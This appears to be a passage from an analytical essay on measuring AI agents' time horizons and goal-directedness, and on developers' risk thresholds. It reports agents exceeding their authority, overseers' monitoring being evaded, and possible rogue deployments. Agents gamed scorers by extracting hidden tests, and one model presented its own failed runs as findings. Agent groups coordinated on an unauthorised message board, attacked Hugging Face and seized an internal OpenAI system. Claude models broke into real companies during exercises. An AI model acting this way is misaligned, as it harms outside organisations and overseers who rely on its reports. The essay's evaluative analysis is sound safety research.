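goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

If random choices would give a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would give a 17 cm tower, and the model builds a 16 cm tower, its goal-directedness is 0.5. To estimate what a model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, such as estimating a block's height from noisy measurements. They then simulated how well a model with those abilities would do on the whole task.

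Most of the eight models tested on tasks with three to five blocks didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure the blocks several times, but measured each one only once before going ahead. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which suggests that how fully a model uses its abilities is a fairly stable trait. An encouraging prompt helped only somewhat.

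These models are now old, and the tasks were simple. A low score could also mean that a model is bad at combining its skills, or that it learned in training to keep its answers short. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to separate ability from effort by also examining a model's internal activity. It tests whether that activity contains information about the agent's surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead.

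How strongly an agent pursues a goal is different from how complex the goal is. The mouse that scores 0.19 and the mouse that scores 0.69 have the same goal, with the same short description. An agent could put little effort into a goal that takes a long description, such as rebuilding gotree, or work persistently at one that takes a short description, such as winning a game. Description length is also a poor guide to difficulty. Across 17 agent benchmarks, Krsteski and Meyer found a rank correlation of only about 0.09 between the length of a task's written description and its difficulty for AI.

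Pursuing a goal strongly can make an agent more dangerous because it gives the agent more reason to look for a way around safeguards, but the effect depends on the goal. Qwen cheated less when it kept trying honest repairs for longer, but an agent equally persistent in pursuing a high test score might cheat more. Everitt and colleagues measured only how strongly models pursued the goal in the prompt, so even a perfect score would not rule out that a model had another goal.

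## Field records: agents at work and in incidents

Experiments on cheating and drift use tasks that researchers designed to tempt agents. AI companies have also begun to publish how agents do on ordinary work, and in 2026 several incidents came to light in which agents attacked real computer systems. Agents seem to manage much shorter tasks on real work than their test horizons suggest, though part of the gap probably comes from how people count the hours. The length of the assigned task would have been almost no help in predicting the attacks.

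### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks to agents, and the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents complete them without anyone stepping in. The success rates below come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The last row is a rough calculation of the 50% time horizon these rates imply under METR's formula, assuming every task is in the middle of its range.

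| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |

On these figures, the horizon doubled about every five months, only somewhat slower than the 3.6 months in reports of METR's latest results. But the same reports put the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at a working week, about 18 times as long as the 2.2 hours found here.

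Much of that gap could arise because OpenAI and METR base their task times on different people. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, and METR's contractors are again 5 to 18 times slower than insiders, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours would take a contractor 10 to 36 hours.

The mix of tasks changed, so better delegation may also explain part of the improvement since March. People still do a lot to keep longer tasks on course. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI had earlier found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI notes that the success charts in that earlier report left out uncertain outcomes, which would make agents look better than they are if many of those outcomes were failures.

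Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. If length alone explained the gap, the coding tasks would have to be about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks, going by how quickly success falls with length in the table. The two kinds of task may differ in typical length, but probably by much less than that.

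Agents also seem to be weak at deciding what is worth doing. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights about training, so this weakness may not last long.

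### Work that people have to accept

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They count this as failure because a person would still have to find and fix what was wrong. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

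Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgement. Epoch AI had already dropped one basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Dropping such tasks keeps scores low, so the test is a better guide to what AI still does badly than to how much of the work it could take over.

The November results are more useful for comparing measures. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's general capability index. That index predicts METR's time horizons very well, but it did not reflect this large difference in how useful the two models were to one employer. This is only one pair of models on one organisation's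 tasks, but a separate measure would need to predict differences like this to be useful.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines why passing tests can overstate success. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems in open-source software that scores each repair with automated tests. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project's code, to review 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

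Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these the second time. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem.

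If reviewers rejected half of an agent's passing work at every task length, its success rate could never exceed 50%, and it would have no 50% time horizon above zero. That would understate the agent's ability. Agents in the study used models from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt with no feedback, while human developers usually get to revise their work. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems.

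The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated ones, so the gap might be growing. METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference shrinks and is no longer statistically significant when only models that were the best at their release are included.

Among dangerous abilities, the gap probably matters more for AI research than for hacking. Researchers have to build on one another's code, so bad code slows down later work, while an attacker's code only has to work once.

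### How long agents run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, from the same period, was nearly five hours, but it measures how long tasks take humans, so Anthropic warns against comparing it directly with turn lengths. The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so greater ability was probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent with more.

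People now use agents much more heavily than before. In October 2026, each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak.

Complexity was more clearly related to oversight. Anthropic had Claude rate the complexity of tasks that customers' agents were doing. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical when a task has more steps, and experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may also set harder tasks.

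A complex goal could therefore give an agent more opportunity to do harm unnoticed, without making it any more capable. This is less worrying because Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and only 0.8% of the actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. Claude produced both the ratings and the judgements about human involvement, without access to any checks that customers carried out later.

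### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The July 2026 intrusion began with a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and describe the intrusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

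Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of text by exploiting a specific weakness in a program, and the instructions ruled out other approaches. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited that way, so many agents had an impossible task.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They mostly discussed how to make the automated scorer pass them. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

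The length of the assigned task couldn't have predicted this danger. Impossible tasks have no human completion time, and for the solvable ones, the time a person needs to exploit one program doesn't indicate whether an agent will attack an outside company instead. Knowing that many of the tasks were impossible would have been more useful, because agents in controlled experiments often cheat when honest attempts are failing.

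The agents' earlier behaviour was an even better warning. By 26 June, agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's internal systems and were using it to leave messages for each other. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate those events in detail, but they suggest that the July attack grew out of an existing tendency, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

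### What a group adds

METR measures time horizons one agent at a time and leaves out work that many agents could share. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that, by sharing work in July, the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

For example, suppose a project needs three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 0.1% chance of making any one of them.

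| Agents | Chance that at least one agent has all three discoveries |
|---|---|
| One | One in a billion |
| 1,200 that can't communicate | About one in 830,000 |
| 1,200 that share every discovery | About 34% |

The numbers are invented, but the attack had a similar structure. One agent posted a finding, another confirmed it, and hundreds more built on it. Running many copies of an agent is therefore much less dangerous if they really are isolated, and a test of one agent can't show what happens if that isolation fails.

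The agents also divided up the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to that agent. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. An ordinary test would score those agents as failures, even though they made the group more capable. Coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, so doubling the number of agents wouldn't necessarily double what they could do.

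The group also influenced what its members were willing to do. During the main part of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help their peers. At least one refused because it judged the attack malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the investigation. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why the others were willing, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training.

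Published scores for single models would have been a poor guide here. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents involved, failed every attempt at AISI's hardest simulated network. Nearly all the rest were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### Single agents in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's incidents show that a single agent can do serious harm. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed its own records and described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

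In all four cases, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in depth |
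| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and took data | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application when it couldn't reach its fictional target | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |

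Anthropic found no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task. A goal that can be stated in one sentence was enough to lead to the attacks, as we would expect from the theory of instrumental convergence. Anthropic's July account describes the techniques as basic, so a threshold based on the hardest attack a model can complete might have missed them.

The seven runs each involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. An agent still working on an exercise after ten hours may well be stuck, and a developer could reasonably have someone check on it. But running time is not the same measure as time horizon, and nobody has published how many ten-hour runs end without trouble.

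In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5, which allows a rough comparison between them. Only the internal model stopped on its own, but it usually continued its attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same record, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. If the newer models have longer horizons, as seems likely, then harmful behaviour fell as horizon length increased. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

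In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly behaved as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

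This kind of behaviour can occur without a configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after AISI deliberately gave it internet access for a test.

### Runs in which nothing happened

These incidents are only the ones that companies detected and disclosed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. The case involving the early version of Opus 4.6 dates from January but went unnoticed until August. Other incidents could easily remain undiscovered, particularly at companies that haven't searched their records.

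The frequency of such incidents is also hard to estimate, even at Anthropic, which has published how many records it searched. Its first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude might have had internet access, and six of them were involved in incidents, or about one in 23,500. A later search of about 481 million records of many kinds found only the seven runs already known, or about one in 69 million. Neither rate measures the risk in runs that resemble the incidents. The incidents had features such as a hacking task, a route to the internet and no safeguards against misuse, and most of the 481 million records probably shared none of them. When Anthropic recreated that combination, harmful behaviour was common. The overall rate may therefore be low more because the combination is rare than because of how the models behave when it arises.

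The investigations have limits too. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. They caught it making errors, and it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any omission that was important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months.

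The incidents also can't show whether models with longer horizons are more likely to cause harm. Companies run their hardest hacking tests on their most capable models, often with safeguards turned off, so those models have more opportunities to attack something real. Even if every incident involved a model with a long horizon, the cause might be the tests rather than the horizon. To tell which, developers would have to publish records of comparable runs, including those without incidents, with the length of each task, whether it had an honest solution, what the agent could access and how many other agents it could contact.

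## Risk assessments: how evaluators and developers use these measures

In 2025 METR could argue that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe partly because its time horizon was only about two hours. By mid-2026 the best models' horizons were too long and too uncertain to support that argument. METR now gives more weight to agents' weak judgement and to whether companies could detect and stop them. AI companies base their thresholds on specific abilities and on how much AI speeds up research.

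### The argument from short horizons

Causing a catastrophe would take a great deal of skilled work, and agents rarely complete projects that would take people much longer than the agents' time horizons. An agent with a short horizon therefore can't cause one, and if horizons grow steadily, people will have plenty of warning before an agent can.

The safety margin looked comfortable in 2025. Causing 100 million deaths would probably take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour, so one work-year, or 2,000 hours, seemed a cautious lower bound. The best agents had horizons of about two hours, a thousandth of that. Closing the gap would take about ten doublings, or five years if horizons doubled every six months. To close it in six months, horizons would have to double every two to three weeks.

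That margin has shrunk quickly. A horizon of one working week is a fiftieth of a work-year. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will reach a horizon of one work-year in about 20 months.

The work-year may also be the wrong threshold, because a year of work may be divisible into much shorter tasks. The relevant length is that of the longest task an agent can't split up, and it isn't obvious that any step towards a catastrophe requires such a task lasting a year. A campaign of cyberattacks on infrastructure, for example, might consist of many shorter tasks, and an agent might fail at it because it lacked programming skill or computing power rather than because any one task was too long. On this view, task length would limit an agent with a reliable one-month horizon no more than it limits people, and even a one-week horizon might conceivably be enough.

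These two positions are closer than they look, because "reliable" requires much more than a 50% success rate. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, an agent with an 80% horizon of one month (167 hours) would have a 50% horizon of about 1,680 hours, which is most of a work-year. With a slope of 1, its 50% horizon would be about 670 hours, which agents would reach about five months sooner than 1,680 hours on the current trend. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how reliable an agent has to be, and it can't be resolved with a 50% horizon alone.

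A model can also sometimes complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Under METR's formula, its 50% and 80% horizons imply a 9% chance of completing a task that takes a person a working week, and a 0.4% chance for one that takes a work-year. Both task lengths are far outside the range where METR had good data, so I wouldn't trust the exact numbers. But a 0.4% chance is not negligible for an agent that can try hundreds of times. The argument therefore also needs a reason why repeated attempts won't work. Two fairly good reasons are that an agent that fails a task once usually fails it again, and that a failed attack may alert people.

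The argument also assumes that the agent works alone. A group of agents can share discoveries, as happened in the July intrusion, and an agent can speed up a project that people are already working on. But software horizons probably overstate how well agents can plan against opponents, which makes the argument stronger than it appears from the raw figures.

### When the margin was large

METR used a careful form of this reasoning in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. It considered three routes to catastrophe: a drastic acceleration of AI research, agents that copy themselves and survive outside human control, and sabotage of AI development. METR argued that all three would require abilities well beyond those of current systems. It also argued that GPT-5's improvement was in line with the trend, that the model fell short of those abilities by a reasonable margin, and that METR's other evidence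 didn't cast serious doubt on this conclusion.

The margin was large enough that a rough measure sufficed. If METR had underestimated GPT-5's horizon by a factor of ten, the true figure would have been about 23 hours, still less than a working week. GPT-5's modest improvement over earlier models also helped. tdo gives the previous best 80% horizon as 20 minutes, only five minutes less than GPT-5's.

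Evaluators soon began to fall back on time horizons when other tests failed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a new model was close to the top score on all its tests of AI research ability, and that the model's heaviest users gave a median estimate of a twofold speed-up in their own work. *wunan's Shortform* quotes the response of METR's Hjalmar Wijk, who thought Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration. But Wijk suspected that users had exaggerated the speed-up and that agents' time horizons were still limited.

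That fallback worked for only a few months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out early in 2026, ran up to 66 hours. A safety argument depends on an upper bound on what a model can do, and METR's tasks could no longer provide a useful one.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already decided to assess whole companies instead of single models. It first tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them.

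METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and the setting an agent works in. A time horizon measures capability, so it could contribute only to the evidence on means.

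Even there it was of limited use. The best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including those that take a professional 10 or 20 hours, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR therefore added other evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks (four of them METR's own), eight open-ended challenges, and information from the companies about how they used agents.

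The results were very uneven. Where agents could easily check their progress, as in rebuilding a program or finding vulnerabilities, they completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They did much worse when they needed strategic judgement or had to anticipate an opponent. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, made no money in any of four runs. In an experiment by another organisation, Andon Labs, an AI running a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

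METR's explanation is that agents are weak where "hill-climbing" is difficult or risky. Hill-climbing means making many small attempts and keeping whatever improves the result. An agent can run tests repeatedly while fixing a bug, but it may get only one attempt at staying hidden. METR's horizon tasks mostly allow trial and error because a program scores them. A long horizon is therefore better evidence that an agent could do the engineering for a rogue deployment than that it could keep the deployment going.

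On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. It knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, of an agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. An agent could still have a reason to start a rogue deployment, since extra computing power would help it finish a difficult task. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could sometimes be evaded.

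METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. But the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

This conclusion is more useful than a horizon in hours because it specifies the harm and the defences that would have to fail. The conclusion also depends on those defences. 80,000 Hours points out that until 2026 people could argue that agents were too unreliable to run a rogue deployment, whatever their goals and however lax the security. That argument now works only if companies actively make a rogue deployment difficult.

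The evidence has gaps. Companies could withdraw at any point without METR disclosing it, and could remove private details. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, but they cover only four weeks in February and March. The July intrusion, which began about four months later, was only partly a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself. However, the agents coordinated and used OpenAI's systems without permission on a scale that would be hard to call small.

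### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

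| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the recent rate. The top of the middle interval is more than five work-years.

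None of the scoring rules measures how well the model could do the work without cheating, which is what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as failure can make the horizon too short, because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removes the most informative data, and it left METR with no data for several of its long tasks. Counting them as successes mixes skill at software with skill at defeating tests. Skill at defeating tests also matters for risk, since much of an intruder's work is getting around restrictions, but hours of human programming are a poor unit for measuring it.

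METR rejected all three figures as measures of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It concluded that the model would not fully automate AI research.

The time horizon contributed very little to this judgement. Even under the strictest scoring, it showed only that the model was at least fairly capable, which nobody doubted. METR needed to rule out that the model was extremely capable, and the horizon couldn't do that. Horizons still mattered indirectly, as part of the evidence for the long-term trend, but METR was now reasoning from the fact that similar models existed and had not automated AI research.

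Comparing a new model with earlier ones is sensible when direct measurement fails, but it can miss gradual change. If each of five successive models has a horizon 1.5 times as long as the one before, none is far beyond its predecessor, but the last has a horizon more than seven times as long as the original. So someone has to periodically reassess from scratch whether the current state of the art is safe.

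METR also said that it focused on capability because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected the model's cheating and concealment, reasoning that OpenAI would probably detect more serious misalignment too. But when METR published this on 26 June, agents had already taken full control of one of OpenAI's internal systems. This suggests that METR overestimated how much detecting some misbehaviour showed about OpenAI's ability to detect the rest. It doesn't refute METR's conclusion about catastrophic risk, and few of the agents in the later attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

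OpenAI also had to approve the evaluation before METR could publish it. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight.

### Thresholds without hours

AI companies publish policies that require stronger precautions once a model crosses certain thresholds. The table gives the thresholds for AI research. OpenAI's thresholds are from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR was still using in June 2026. Google's are from its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework and may have changed since.

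| Developer | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model can fully automate AI research, as shown by superhuman research ability or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |
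| Google | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

None of these thresholds uses a time horizon. Anthropic's 2024 policy did include an early-warning checkpoint based on task length, which a model reached if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The checkpoint did not define danger, and a model with a 12-hour horizon would probably have reached it.

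Measures of research acceleration are closer to the harm that worries people. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defends using them because the ultimate concern is AI that greatly speeds up research in general. AI research is the first concern because faster progress there could quickly produce much more capable systems. A company that sets a threshold at a 100-hour horizon would still need to estimate how much a 100-hour model speeds up its research, and nobody has a reliable formula for that.

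A threshold in hours would also be easy to dispute. If OpenAI had set one at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under METR's usual scoring rule and above it under the other two rules. The choice between test tasks and real work makes a similar difference. Naam calculates that horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long when extrapolated from general benchmark scores as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

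Specific thresholds also let a company treat the same model differently in different areas, whereas a single horizon would hide the differences between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the whole GPT-5.6 family High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI didn't rate the models Critical in cybersecurity because in its tests they couldn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without help.

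The main drawback of measuring acceleration is that it gives late warning. A company can measure a model's horizon before release, but it can measure how much the model speeds up research only after researchers have used the model. Suppose a capability index normally rises by one point a month and then starts to rise by two. After three months it is only three points above the old trend, which could easily be noise. By the time the change is clear, the company may have been working at the faster pace for half a year or more.

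METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, which requires a forecast, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model, which requires internal data. METR had ten business days of access for testing. It used five difficult tasks rather than fitting a curve to 228 timed tasks. One of the five was a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

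### Acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold is the first of these to face a detailed outside check. The company's case that it was still below the threshold had been weakening for months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion of low risk inadequately supported. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are poor at judging how much AI helps them. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how AI could greatly speed up research before it can fully automate it.

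In August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because models were reaching the limits of its most concrete tests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that report.

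On 22 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling caused by AI, and that the model was far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic described outside testing as consistent with this, although METR had said its evaluation was not meant to check compliance with any threshold.

METR staff were by then partway through an 11-week investigation inside the company. They examined internal benchmark results, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

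- Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.
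- METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

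Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how one interprets the threshold. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. The threshold would then be unmet if only AI's contribution counts, but roughly met if the whole acceleration counts as long as AI is the main cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the second interpretation and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.) Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statistical uncertainty is larger than the gap between these positions, so I don't think the public evidence settles whether Anthropic has met it.

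In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative from the public version, out of concern that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but outsiders can't check the attribution to AI, and METR says much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation.

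Doubling the pace of progress would require much more than doubling the speed of each researcher. AI improves through both more computing power and better software. Cotra estimates that if software normally accounts for half to two thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace without faster growth in computing power. To allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

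Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in the sense that

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power grows as before, producing output two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

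I don't put much weight on that agreement, because people often overestimate how much AI helps them and the calculation is sensitive to its starting point. If total progress were only 1.3 times as fast, which METR considers possible, the same formula would give a labour speed-up of about two to three times, before any adjustment for ideas getting harder to find. But the direction is right, since a modest change in overall progress can come with a large change in how much work AI is doing.

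Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. This would require each gain in ability to speed up research more than the growing difficulty of the research slows it down. One year of data from one company can't establish that, though METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

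This is also the clearest reason to worry before models reach a very long horizon. METR's own tests from the same autumn suggest that the best models have horizons of about a working week on software and are still poor at research judgement. If METR is right about Anthropic, such models have already helped to double the pace of progress there, because people supplied the judgement. An agent can shorten the time people have to check its successors even if it can't finish a year-long research project alone.

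In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An early warning should come while the risk is still low, but it is useful only if the company recognises the crossing soon enough to act on it.
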